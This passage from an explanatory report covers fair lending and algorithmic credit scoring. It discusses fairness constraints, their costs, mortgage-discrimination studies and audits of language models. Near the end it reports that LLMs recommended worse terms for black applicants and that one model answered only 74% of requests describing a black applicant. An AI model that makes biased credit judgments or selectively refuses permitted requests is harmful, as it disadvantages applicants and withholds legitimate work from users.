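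Upstart accepted almost all of the recommendations, but not the standard for deciding when an alternative performs well enough. Suppose the current model scores 0.750 on a measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 0.745 to 0.755, and the alternative scores 0.747. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within that range. Upstart instead estimates the difference between the two scores directly. If the models make mostly the same mistakes, this estimate can be much more precise, perhaps 0.003 give or take 0.001, and Upstart could conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

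Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether a difference exists. The monitor was concerned with whether such a small difference would matter in practice, since any model's performance varies by more than that from one period to the next. But if the range in the monitor's rule reflects a shortage of data, a lender with fewer records has a wider range and must accept a larger loss. A fixed tolerance, stated in dollars or expected defaults, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the number.

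Upstart argued that it depends on banks and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy, so it could not accept a tolerance that might suit an ordinary bank. The monitor estimated that the alternatives would probably have benefited Upstart directly but could have hurt it indirectly through their effects on its partners. An alternative was almost indistinguishable from the current model at predicting default alone, so the disagreement depended partly on whether predicting early repayment is a legitimate need. If a court counted only default, Upstart's case for rejecting the alternative would have been weak.

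Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed on whether a less discriminatory model must perform as well as the current one. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that a lender that demands equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, because the current model was already optimized for that measure, and that even an elaborate search could then become "window-dressing".

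Upstart now searches for less discriminatory models with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first model's results and feeds back corrections. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* promotes the method as a way to improve fairness while keeping risk estimates accurate. The monitor did not check the results. Upstart planned to use the technique against disparate impact only when the AIR fell below 0.80, citing operating costs, and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended adversarial debiasing for both ranges.

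### A similar duty under consumer protection law

Consumer protection law may provide another basis for requiring lenders to search for less discriminatory models. Federal law bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices (UDAP), and every state has a similar statute. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid it, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. *Algorithmic UDAP* applies this test to credit models. A wrongful refusal can cause real financial harm, and applicants can't avoid it by changing their race or sex. The third condition doesn't mention alternative models, but if one would do much less harm with little loss of accuracy, the benefits of keeping the current model look small.

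The resulting rule differs from the usual tolerance. Suppose one alternative loses 3 points of accuracy and narrows the approval gap by 15 points. It fails a 2-point tolerance, even though the gain in fairness is five times the loss in accuracy. Another alternative loses 1 point and narrows the gap by half a point. It meets the tolerance, but the gain is only half the loss. *Algorithmic UDAP* reports both patterns in simulations with 250 to 464 models for each of three public data sets. In German credit data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5% in accuracy. They could pass an unfairness test based on costs and benefits but would fail every tolerance the researchers tried.

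Nobody has settled how many points of fairness are worth one point of accuracy, so the paper tries ratios from one to four. It counts only predictive accuracy as a benefit, and a court that also counted cheaper or more widely available credit would allow more models.

A more basic objection is that these statutes don't mention discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission first used its unfairness power against discrimination in 2022, in a case against the car dealer Passport Automotive. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the law is not an anti-discrimination statute. That year the CFPB also wrote into its examination manual that discrimination can be unfair, but a federal court struck down the change in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Federal agencies are also retreating from disparate impact, so state attorneys general are the most likely to make this argument. But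 seven states exempt most lenders from their unfair-practices laws.

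## Training under a fairness constraint and what it costs

Lenders that search for a less discriminatory model usually train many candidates for accuracy and then pick one with a small gap between groups. A lender can instead try to reduce the gap directly by altering the training data, adding fairness to the training objective, or setting a separate cutoff for each group. Whether US law allows a method depends largely on how it uses applicants' group membership.

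### Altering the training data

Reweighting changes how much each past loan counts in training. A loan to a member of group g with outcome y gets the weight:

w(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g) is the share of past borrowers in group g, P(y) is the share with outcome y, and P(g, y) is the share with both. If the lender in the running example knew the outcome for all 2,000 applicants, each defaulter would get a weight of 1.35 in group A and 0.79 in group B, and each repayer would get 0.95 in A and 1.05 in B. Both groups would then have a weighted default rate of 15.5%.

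Reweighting makes a pure proxy, such as shopping at the discount chain, useless for prediction, because shoppers and non-shoppers default at the same rate in the reweighted data. It doesn't remove differences in risk within each group. A blind model trained on the reweighted data would estimate the middle band's risk at 15.3% instead of 15% and the high-risk band's at 37.7% instead of 40%. The lender would still approve 900 people in A and 700 in B.

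Another method, the disparate impact remover, changes the inputs. It might replace each applicant's income with a figure based only on their rank within their own group, so that applicants at the 70th percentile of A and of B get the same figure. Reweighting requires only past borrowers' group membership, but the remover also requires each new applicant's, because it converts the two groups' incomes differently. Converting an applicant's income according to their group would be disparate treatment under ECOA.

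### Adding fairness to the training objective

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average prediction error on past loans, L(f). A fairness constraint also limits the gap:

minimise L(f), subject to |approval rate of A − approval rate of B| ≤ ε

A penalty allows any gap but makes it costly:

minimise L(f) + λ · |approval rate of A − approval rate of B|

Here ε is the largest gap the lender will accept, and λ sets how much accuracy it will give up to narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues show that when the lender maximises profit instead of accuracy, raising λ moves the best policy from the most profitable one towards full equality.

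*Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes several variants. One requires the lower group's rate to be at least a fraction σ of the higher group's. Applied to approval rates with σ = 0.8, this makes the four-fifths benchmark a training rule. Another penalises the model according to how much its decisions reveal about group membership. In the paper's version of adversarial debiasing, the technique Upstart adopted, the second network is trained to infer each person's group from the model's prediction and the true outcome, and the model is penalised when the inference is correct. Because the second network's inputs include whether the person repaid, this method pushes the model towards equalised odds rather than equal approval rates.

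What the lender penalises matters as much as the weight it gives the penalty. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) distinguish an egalitarian penalty, on the gap between groups, from a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls), on the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Suppose the example lender could choose applicants by group. If it subtracted λ from its profit for each approval by which the two groups differed, it would change nothing below λ = 1. Above that, it would turn away 200 people from A's middle band, who earn it only 1 each, and approve nobody new. If it instead subtracted λ for each refusal in B, it would change nothing below λ = 14, and above that it would approve 200 people from B's high-risk band.

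A blind model cannot do either, because group membership is not one of its inputs. If its only input is the risk band, it can equalise approval rates only by approving everyone, which cuts profit from 7,000 to 1,400, or by approving nobody. If its inputs also include where people shop, it can approve the high-risk applicants who use the discount chain, 240 from B and 20 from A. This brings approvals to 920 in A and 940 in B, and reduces profit by 3,640. A fairness constraint can therefore lead a blind model to use a proxy that an accurate model would not have used.

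This makes the method's legality uncertain. The finished model gives the same score to two people with the same file, whatever their race. But Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction, and this lender used race to train the model. The CFPB's 2026 rule also bans neutral criteria that a lender designs as proxies to help or harm a group, and the shopping variable in this example could be one. Fang and colleagues, whose own method uses group membership only in training, advise lenders to use their measure first for audits, and to train models with it only if they have legal authority.

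### Setting cutoffs by group

A lender can keep the model unchanged and adjust how it turns predictions into decisions. It might approve applicants from group A below one predicted risk and those from group B below a higher one, using a lottery to choose among applicants in the same risk band when a cutoff falls inside it. A related method, reject option classification, changes decisions only for uncertain cases near the cutoff, where it approves members of the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else. These methods do not require access to the model or its training data, so they would work even on a score bought from another company.

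To apply separate cutoffs, a lender needs to know or estimate each new applicant's group. Outside the special purpose programmes that ECOA permits, a separate cutoff by race or sex is disparate treatment. Estimating race with BISG would not avoid this, since the lender would still treat people differently because of race. Age is a partial exception, because a sound scoring system may favour applicants aged 62 or over.

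| Method | Group of past applicants | Group of new applicants | Disparate treatment under ECOA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting past loans | Needed | Not needed | Uncertain |
| Rewriting inputs by group | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Constraint or penalty in training | Needed | Not needed | Uncertain |
| Cutoffs by group | Needed to set the cutoffs | Needed | Yes |

### What equal approval rates cost in the example

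If the lender could choose applicants by group, it could narrow the gap by approving more people from B or fewer from A:

| Change | Approved in A | Approved in B | AIR | Profit | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 700 | 0.78 | 7,000 | – |
| Refuse 25 from A's middle band | 875 | 700 | 0.80 | 6,975 | 0.4% |
| Approve 20 from B's high-risk band | 900 | 720 | 0.80 | 6,720 | 4% |
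| Refuse 200 from A's middle band | 700 | 700 | 1.00 | 6,800 | 2.9% |
| Approve 200 from B's high-risk band | 900 | 900 | 1.00 | 4,200 | 40% |

Approving 200 more people from B gives loans to 120 who will repay and 80 who will default. This costs the lender 2,800 in profit, or about 23 for each additional repayer. Refusing 200 people from A achieves the same AIR and costs only 200 in profit, but it helps nobody. A regulator that looked only at the AIR could not tell the two policies apart, and a lender would have a strong reason to choose the cheaper one.

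The policies described earlier for meeting equal opportunity and equalised odds also cost little, because they cut approvals. The first reduces profit by 162, or 2.3%, and the second by 339, or 4.8%.

The coarse bands exaggerate the cost of lending more to B, because the next applicants have a 40% risk of default. Most real scores are finer. If B had 200 applicants with a 20% risk, just above the break-even point of 16.7%, the lender would lose 2 on each, or 400 in total. The cost of equality depends mainly on how many of the disadvantaged group's refused applicants are close to the cutoff.

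### The benchmark by Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (first released in 2021), by Nikita Kozodoi, Johannes Jacob and Stefan Lessmann, was an early test of these methods on real loans. They compared eight methods with an unconstrained model on seven data sets, which had between 1,000 and 307,511 applications each and default rates from 4% to 33%. The protected group was applicants under 25. They measured profit and the average gap between the groups' error rates on loans held back from training.

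| Method | Where it intervenes | Change in profit | Change in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Data | −23.0% | −61.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | Data | −10.6% | −4.5% |
| Penalty on information about group | Training | −4.3% | −9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −13.9% | −3.0% |
| Constraint on the ratio between groups | Training | −7.3% | +20.9% |
| Reject option classification | Decisions | −30.7% | −74.6% |
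| Group cutoffs for equalised odds | Decisions | −59.7% | +11.1% |
| Separate recalibration of each group | Decisions | −27.0% | +108.5% |

Every method reduced profit and widened the gap in predictive value, and three also widened the gap in error rates. The group cutoffs reduced profit the most and widened the gap they were designed to close. The gaps in approval rates and error rates usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.95. When base rates differ between groups, a lender can often reduce both of these gaps, though it cannot eliminate both with a useful model.

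When the researchers looked only at the best combinations of profit and fairness on each data set, they found that a lender could bring the error-rate gap below 0.2 (20 percentage points) by giving up an average of 4.9% of profit. Removing the gap completely cost more than 35% of profit.

The profit figures depend on generous assumptions about default. The researchers assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent, that 55% of defaulters eventually repay everything, and that 10% repay nothing. The average default then costs 27.5% of the loan, barely more than a good loan earns. In the running example, a default costs five times what a good loan earns, so lending to riskier people would be far more expensive. The choice of protected group also limits what the study shows about US compliance, because ECOA allows a sound scoring system to deduct points for being under 25.

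### Tests on mortgages in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies report smaller losses, but most measure accuracy instead of profit. In the mortgage data that Fang and colleagues used, an unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.724. Training for equal approval rates left it at 0.724, and training for equalised odds lowered it to 0.722. Men and women in these data had similar default rates and credit scores, so the constraints had only a small gap to correct. The result is therefore limited evidence of how much a constraint would reduce a model's performance where default rates differ as much as they do between racial groups.

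Fang and colleagues penalized differences in the effort that refused men and women would need to gain approval, and their results show how a model can become fairer by lending less. The simpler version of the penalty left expected losses broadly stable but reduced interest revenue, which they attribute to the model refusing some marginal applicants whom the original would have approved. The version that accounts for links between inputs kept revenue near its original level but raised expected losses, mostly at the smallest penalty they tried. Risk-adjusted returns fell under both versions but remained positive. The loans date from 2018, so payment relief during the pandemic may have hidden some defaults.

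The National Fair Housing Alliance got better results on racial gaps when it applied a training method called distribution matching to mortgage underwriting and pricing models, according to Samad and colleagues, several of whom work there. They report that racial disparities in approvals fell by 13% and borrowing costs for black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. This is an advocacy group's test of its own method, and profit may change even when accuracy does not. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, two models with almost the same AUC approved noticeably different shares of black applicants.

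A lender may also be able to target the variables behind a gap. Atif and Giudici report that Hurlin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to do this. The first removes a variable and retrains the model. The second, neutralising, keeps the trained model but stops the variable from affecting scores. Retraining did not necessarily restore fairness and could greatly reduce accuracy, partly because correlated variables took the removed variable's place. Neutralising selected variables sometimes improved fairness with little loss of performance.

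### Refusing more people or lending too much

In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) call it "leveling down" when a fairness constraint makes one or both groups worse off. Refusing 200 people from A's middle band is an example. But a constraint can also harm the group it is meant to protect, by pushing a lender to make loans that people in that group cannot repay.

The size of the groups can determine which of these happens. In the example, the lender can equalise approval rates by lending more to B, at a cost of 14 for each extra loan, or by lending less to A, at a cost of 1 for each refusal. With 1,000 applicants from each group, refusing people from A is far cheaper. If A instead had 15,000 applicants with the same mix of risks, the lender would have to refuse 3,000 of them, at a cost of 3,000, or approve 200 more from B, at a cost of 2,800. It would choose the loans to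 B, and 80 of those borrowers would default. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when the disadvantaged group is small enough, equal approval rates can cause so much lending to it that its average credit score falls.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested how fairness constraints change borrowers' credit scores, using the Federal Reserve Board's 2003 data on black and white people. It assumed that repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the risk of default is below one in three. Requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of black people when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned. At the higher cost, the lender breaks even only if the default risk is below 9%, instead of 20%, so it approves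 fewer people in both groups and can equalize approval rates with fewer risky loans. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case.

Equal opportunity can reduce a disadvantaged group's access to loans. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens if, without the constraint, the lender would approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its repayers. Equalising the repayers' approval rates then means refusing more people from the disadvantaged group.

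Their alternative is to pursue the borrowers' welfare directly. The lender sets the largest loss of profit it will accept, δ, and solves:

maximise the average change in B's credit scores, subject to profit ≥ maximum profit − δ

If a borrower's score rises 10 points for repaying and falls 30 for defaulting, a loan raises the score on average when the risk of default is below 25%. The lender would therefore spend its budget on applicants in B whose risk is between 16.7%, its own break-even point, and 25%. The example has nobody in that range, so the lender would change nothing. This approach avoids harmful loans only if the lender can predict how a loan will affect each borrower. It also treats the credit score as a measure of welfare, though someone who needs a car to get to work might reasonably accept a risk to their score.

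A constraint is less likely to do harm when the lender has overestimated the group's risk. If B's high-risk applicants actually had a 20% chance of default, each loan would raise the borrower's score by 2 points on average and cost the lender only 2. The blind model in the audit by Coots and colleagues overestimated risk for women but not for black borrowers.

### When more lending pays off later

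Liu and colleagues looked at one round of loans, but a lender that approves someone just past its break-even point may gain a better customer for the next round. Suppose the first loan to an applicant with a 17% risk of default loses 0.2 on average. If the borrower repays and moves into the low-risk band, a second loan earns 7, and if the borrower defaults, the lender refuses next time. The chance of a second loan is worth 0.83 × 7, or 5.8, so lending earns 5.6 overall. For an applicant with a 40% risk, the first loan loses 14 and the chance of a second is worth 0.6 × 7, or 4.2, so lending loses 9.8 overall.

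Valdrighi and colleagues turn this argument into a formal reply. They compare how well each policy performs on the population after its loans and refusals have changed people's scores. They prove that, with a Rawlsian penalty, some fairer policy is at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group as one that ignores fairness, and better for one of them. The main condition is that approving people at the break-even point leaves them, on average, cheaper for the lender to serve than refusing them would. If the lender counts only the results of loans it makes, this condition holds whenever repaying a loan makes a borrower more likely to repay the next one.

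The simulation used 500,000 applicants, the Board's 2003 scores, and a default that cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, as in the running example. The most profitable cutoff for black applicants was about 655. If repaying raised a score by 75 points, the lender did better in the next round with a more lenient cutoff, down to about 580. If repaying raised it by 150 points, the cutoff could go down to about 550. The cutoff for white applicants did not change.

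An egalitarian penalty had the opposite effect on the lender, which made the most profit with no penalty. The penalty also raised the cutoff for white applicants from around 600 to 700, and the profit lost on this much larger group outweighed the gain from black applicants.

These comparisons leave out the lender's losses in the first round. This omission matters little for applicants very close to the break-even point, but a cutoff 75 points lower also admits people on whom the lender may lose a lot of money. The reply therefore supports modest extra lending near the cutoff more strongly than full equality. It also depends on the lender keeping its successful borrowers, who may take their improved scores to a competitor.

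Accuracy can be a misleading measure of success here. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. More lending made black applicants less creditworthy, yet accuracy improved because the model could correctly reject people whose creditworthiness earlier loans had damaged. A measure based on the profits and losses from approved loans did not improve.

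The results of simulations over many rounds also depend on their assumptions. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), the disadvantaged group stagnated under unconstrained lending while the other group advanced, but both groups improved under an equal opportunity constraint. Requiring equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group, then left everyone better off. Researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* found that the same constraint "can have opposite impact" in different settings. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence on how real loans change borrowers' finances, in addition to longer simulations.

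### Incentives to improve the model

A fairness constraint may also change how much a lender invests in its model. In *'Un'Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2020) analyse a firm that must meet a criterion such as equal opportunity and can choose how much to spend on learning. They find that investment falls when mistakes are costly, which is when accuracy is most valuable. The journal version concludes that such requirements can make everyone worse off, including the protected group.

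The running example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a new data source would identify 60 people in A's high-risk band whose default risk is only 12%, but no such people in B. Each of these loans earns 2.8, so the data are worth 168 to an unconstrained lender. A lender that must keep approval rates equal has already cut A's approvals to 700 to match B's. It can use the data only to replace 60 of A's middle-band borrowers, who earn 1 each, so it gains 1.8 per loan, or 108 in total. At a price of 150, only the unconstrained lender would buy the data.

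Hardt and colleagues argued the opposite, that equal opportunity encourages lenders to learn more about groups they assess badly. The cash-flow variable from the previous section, which mostly finds good applicants in B, supports their argument. It is worth 336 to an unconstrained lender but 416 to one that must equalize approval rates, because each new borrower from B also lets the lender approve another from A. A constraint can therefore weaken or strengthen the incentive to learn more, depending on which group the new data describe. Fu and colleagues' result is a serious warning about general spending on accuracy, but it does not rule out more investment in understanding the disadvantaged group.

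### Prices and the pool of applicants

A lender constrained on approvals can still adjust prices, and a constraint on prices can change who applies. Cohen and colleagues (2022) studied how fairness rules affect prices and welfare. Fang and colleagues describe this work as a model of interest rates in a competitive credit market, but *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) describes it as a study of pricing in general, so Cohen and colleagues' results may not be specific to lending. In a 2025 follow-up, according to Fang and colleagues, loan demand and the mix of applicants respond to the lender's policy, and a fixed constraint can have unintended long-run consequences.

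Suppose the example lender prices for risk, earning 7.9 on each repaid low-risk loan and 14.7 on each repaid middle-band loan. Average charges are 10.2 in A and 11.8 in B, because B has more middle-band borrowers. If a rule required equal averages, the lender could charge everyone 10.7 and make the same total profit. Middle-band borrowers would pay less, but low-risk borrowers, including 300 in B, would pay more.

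If those low-risk borrowers left, the lender would earn only 1.6 on each remaining loan instead of 5. To restore its profit per loan, it would have to raise the charge to 14.7, which would leave the middle-band borrowers no better off than before. This outcome is less likely if the rule applies to every lender, because low-risk borrowers could then avoid the higher charge only by not borrowing. It is also less likely if people rarely compare offers.

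*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) simulated consumer credit with five competing lenders. A simple rule restricting risk-based interest rates raised a fairness score from 0.660 to 0.712, but it reduced profits and increased participation only modestly. A more flexible rule, which software learned by trial and error, raised social welfare 15% above its level in the unregulated market and 22% above its level under the simple rule. The simple rule therefore left welfare about 6% lower than no rule did. However, more customers opted out of borrowing under the flexible rule.

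## Evidence on whether scoring models widen or narrow gaps in credit

A scoring model's effect on credit gaps depends on what it replaces, which may be a loan officer, an older formula or a model with less data. In US mortgage lending, software that is not given applicants' race recommends approval far less often for black applicants than for white applicants, because their recorded finances differ. More accurate formulas and richer data can widen or narrow the gap.

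### Loan officers and mortgage software

Most US mortgage applications go through an automated underwriting system. The main ones belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages. The software uses credit history, savings, and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter makes the final decision and can overrule the software's recommendation either way. Since 2018, HMDA data have included both the software's recommendation and the final decision.

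Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, used a confidential version of these data that includes credit scores. Across nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, lenders denied 18% of black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Had they followed the software every time, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. It shrinks when the comparison is between applicants who are more alike:

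| What the compared applicants have in common | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| The software's recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also credit score, debts, income, loan size, county and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

Using similarly detailed controls, Munnell and colleagues (1996) found unexplained gaps of about 8 points for black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the later fall in these gaps to better compliance with fair lending law. Automated underwriting also spread over those years, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of better compliance.

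Even the remaining 2 points may overstate unequal treatment. The software recommended approval 1.5 points less often for black applicants than for white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Since the software does not use race as an input, the two groups must have differed in some way the data don't record, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how readily they refused white applicants. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minorities, and the most lenient had almost none. This suggests that strict lenders set a higher bar on some unrecorded characteristic, which fewer minority applicants meet. The explanation is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software's recommendations showed almost no unexplained gap for them.

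The study tests only for disparate treatment, which is its main limitation. It takes credit scores and incomes as given and does not test whether lenders need standards stricter than the software's. Among 48 lenders with suitable repayment data, the stricter ones had fewer late payers, so the extra standards seem to reduce risk. But the government bears most of the losses on these loans, and Bhutta and colleagues doubt that the lower risk fully justifies the burden on minority applicants.

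Automation may also leave other parts of the process unchanged. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials of Hispanic and Asian applicants to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In survey data, minority borrowers also received poorer service, such as late closings. An applicant who gets less help with the paperwork may be denied over missing or unverified information even if the software recommended approval.

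### Gaps at online lenders

Bhutta and colleagues found that unexplained denials of minority applicants were, if anything, more common at fintech lenders, which never meet their customers. This suggests that the prejudice of individual loan officers does not cause most of the remaining gap.

The evidence on prices is mixed. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studied loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had securitised or the FHA had insured. Because these institutions cover most of the default risk, a lender has little reason to charge one borrower more than another of equivalent risk. Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid higher interest rates, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. Fintech lenders had similar gaps to other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller gaps on FHA loans made from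 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

This comparison is incomplete because an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee, in exchange for a lower rate. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reported that Federal Reserve economists had found black and Hispanic borrowers' rates to be 2 to 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher, but that these borrowers had paid fewer points, which offset the difference. In the 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of 1 basis point for black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. Unexplained differences in fees were $40 and $80 on a $200,000 loan. These amounts are small for a single borrower but add up across a large market.

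*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial disparities in access to mortgages but slightly larger ones in cost. Lenders that rely more on software may differ in other ways, so automation may not be the cause. Unequal access persisted even among similar applicants to the same loan officer, while cost disparities were close to zero overall. Mispricing can also favour a minority. The audit by Coots and colleagues found that a fully automated platform charged black borrowers too little for their risk.

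### When a more accurate formula replaces an older one

Most lenders already use some kind of model, so the practical question for them is how a better one would affect gaps in credit. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with traditional methods and with machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from it. In a simulated credit market, it widened differences in interest rates both between and within groups. However, Bhutta and colleagues note that the newer models could slightly reduce gaps in denials.

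A flexible model could widen a gap by inferring applicants' race from other inputs, or by capturing the link between finances and default more accurately. Fuster and colleagues found that the second effect accounted for most of the change, so removing proxies for race would have done little to prevent it. The study estimated prices with a simple model of the market, so it doesn't show what lenders charged after adopting machine learning.

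In the running example, better predictions can either widen or narrow gaps in credit. Suppose a new model separates each group's middle band into two halves, one with a default risk of 10% and the other with a risk of 20%. The lender, which breaks even at 16.7%, now refuses the riskier half. Suppose instead that the new model separates the high-risk band into a quarter with a risk of only 10% and a remainder with a risk of 50%. The lender then approves that quarter.

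| | Approved in A | Approved in B | AIR | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 900 | 700 | 0.78 | 7,000 |
| New model divides the middle band | 750 | 500 | 0.67 | 7,700 |
| New model divides the high-risk band | 925 | 775 | 0.84 | 7,400 |

Both new models are more accurate for both groups and more profitable, and neither uses group membership. The first widens the gap in approvals because it identifies the riskier half of the middle band, whom the lender had been approving, and B has more people in that band. The second narrows the gap because it identifies good borrowers among those the lender had been refusing. A real model would do some of each. If the lender charged the riskier half of the middle band more instead of refusing them, the first model would widen the gap in prices.

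Evidence from the UK is more reassuring. In *Algorithmic fairness in credit scoring*, Bono, Croxson and Giles (2021) used the credit files of 800,000 borrowers to simulate a switch from logistic regression to machine learning. Machine learning predicted default better and, according to Atif and Giudici's summary of the study, did not systematically worsen fairness for protected or other sensitive groups. Logistic regression already performed differently for different groups, and the machine learning models neither removed nor enlarged those differences.

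The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different outcomes. Fuster and colleagues examined whose predicted risk and interest rate would fall, while Bono and colleagues examined how accurate the predictions were for each group and how often they were wrong. A model can become more accurate for everyone and still reveal that more people in one group are risky, as happens when the middle band is divided. The studies also cover different countries, kinds of credit and protected groups. The UK result is good evidence that machine learning need not make predictions less reliable for minorities, but weak evidence about who would pay more. The UK study, like the US one, is a simulation.

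Averages over all loans can also hide differences between models. Atif and Giudici describe two studies of HMDA data that compared logistic regression with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found the random forest fairer. Babaei and colleagues (2025) found that race appeared to have little influence across all applications but a strong influence among large loans, where both types of model were unfair. Both studies modelled lenders' decisions rather than defaults.

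### Thin files and noisy scores

No formula can recover information that the credit file lacks. A score based on a thin file, one with few accounts or a short history, is noisy, which means it separates good borrowers from bad ones poorly. It is not necessarily too high or too low on average.

Suppose that 10% of the people in each risk band of group A, and half of those in each band of group B, have credit files too thin for the model to distinguish their risks. These 600 people, 100 from A and 500 from B, have an average default risk of 18.2%, and the lender refuses them all. Approvals fall from 900 to 810 in A and from 700 to 350 in B, and the AIR drops from 0.78 to 0.43. Those refused include 150 people in B whose default risk is only 5%. The lender's profit also falls, by 1,700.

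Noise can also increase approvals. A lender rejects thin-file applicants as a group when their average risk is too high, but if it could break even at a default risk of 19%, it would approve all 600, including 160 people from the high-risk band. It would then lend to 910 people in A and 850 in B. The gap would be smaller than with good data, but many of the extra borrowers would default.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used US credit scores are roughly 5 to 10% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because these applicants' credit reports contain so little information. Problems with the scoring formulas, such as being unable to use race, mattered much less. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut disparities in mortgage approvals by about half. That estimate comes from an economic model of how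 lenders would respond, and it assumes that someone could collect the missing information.

Better data could therefore both reduce the gap and raise profit, unlike most constraints on training. But a lender that pays to collect the data may lose some of the benefit if competitors can see the same records and attract its new customers.

Richer data will not necessarily help the disadvantaged group as a whole. Bakker and colleagues' finding that scores understate black borrowers' average risk is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, because such scores can still fail to identify the many black borrowers who pay reliably. New data might raise those borrowers' scores and lower the scores of others in the group.

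The effect of adding new data therefore depends on the kind of data. Rent records can help reliable tenants, and Fannie Mae added rent history to its software after the period that Bhutta and colleagues studied. A full record of household bills might instead lower some young adults' scores, because Bakker and colleagues found that young adults most often fall behind on these bills. To know the effect, a lender would have to test the new data against actual repayment, separately for each group.

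### Language models judging mortgage applications

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text instead of a lender's repayment records. Researchers audit them by sending the same application many times and changing only a detail that indicates the applicant's race or sex.

In April 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from HMDA data and gave each an invented credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They stated the applicant's race in some versions and implied it through a name or city in others.

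| How the application indicated race | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None detectable | 14 basis points |
| Stated, with an instruction to obey fair lending law | About 2.5 points | About 25 basis points |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| City with many or few black residents | None detectable | 6 basis points |

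All the gaps disadvantaged black applicants, and they were larger for people with low credit scores. When race was stated, black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also recommended higher interest rates for black applicants. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, answered only 74% of the requests that described the applicant as black.

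A lender would have no lawful reason to tell the model an applicant's race, so the results for names and cities are more relevant. When Bowen and colleagues left race out, the model's suggested rates closely followed those of real lenders and showed no racial gap after accounting for credit risk. Deleting names and addresses would therefore have been a more reliable remedy for these models than an instruction, which left part of the gap in rates.

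*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), another early audit, gave five models a mortgage applicant's race, income, credit score and loan details. Four of them produced larger racial gaps in interest rates than Popick (2022) found in human lending decisions with similar controls. Developers have since replaced the models in both audits, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### Audits of newer language models

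Later audits have found smaller gaps, and some in the opposite direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most released in 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five models approved women more often than otherwise identical men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured ethnic minorities by 2 to 6 points. These gaps would still be a legal problem, since ECOA protects men and white applicants too.

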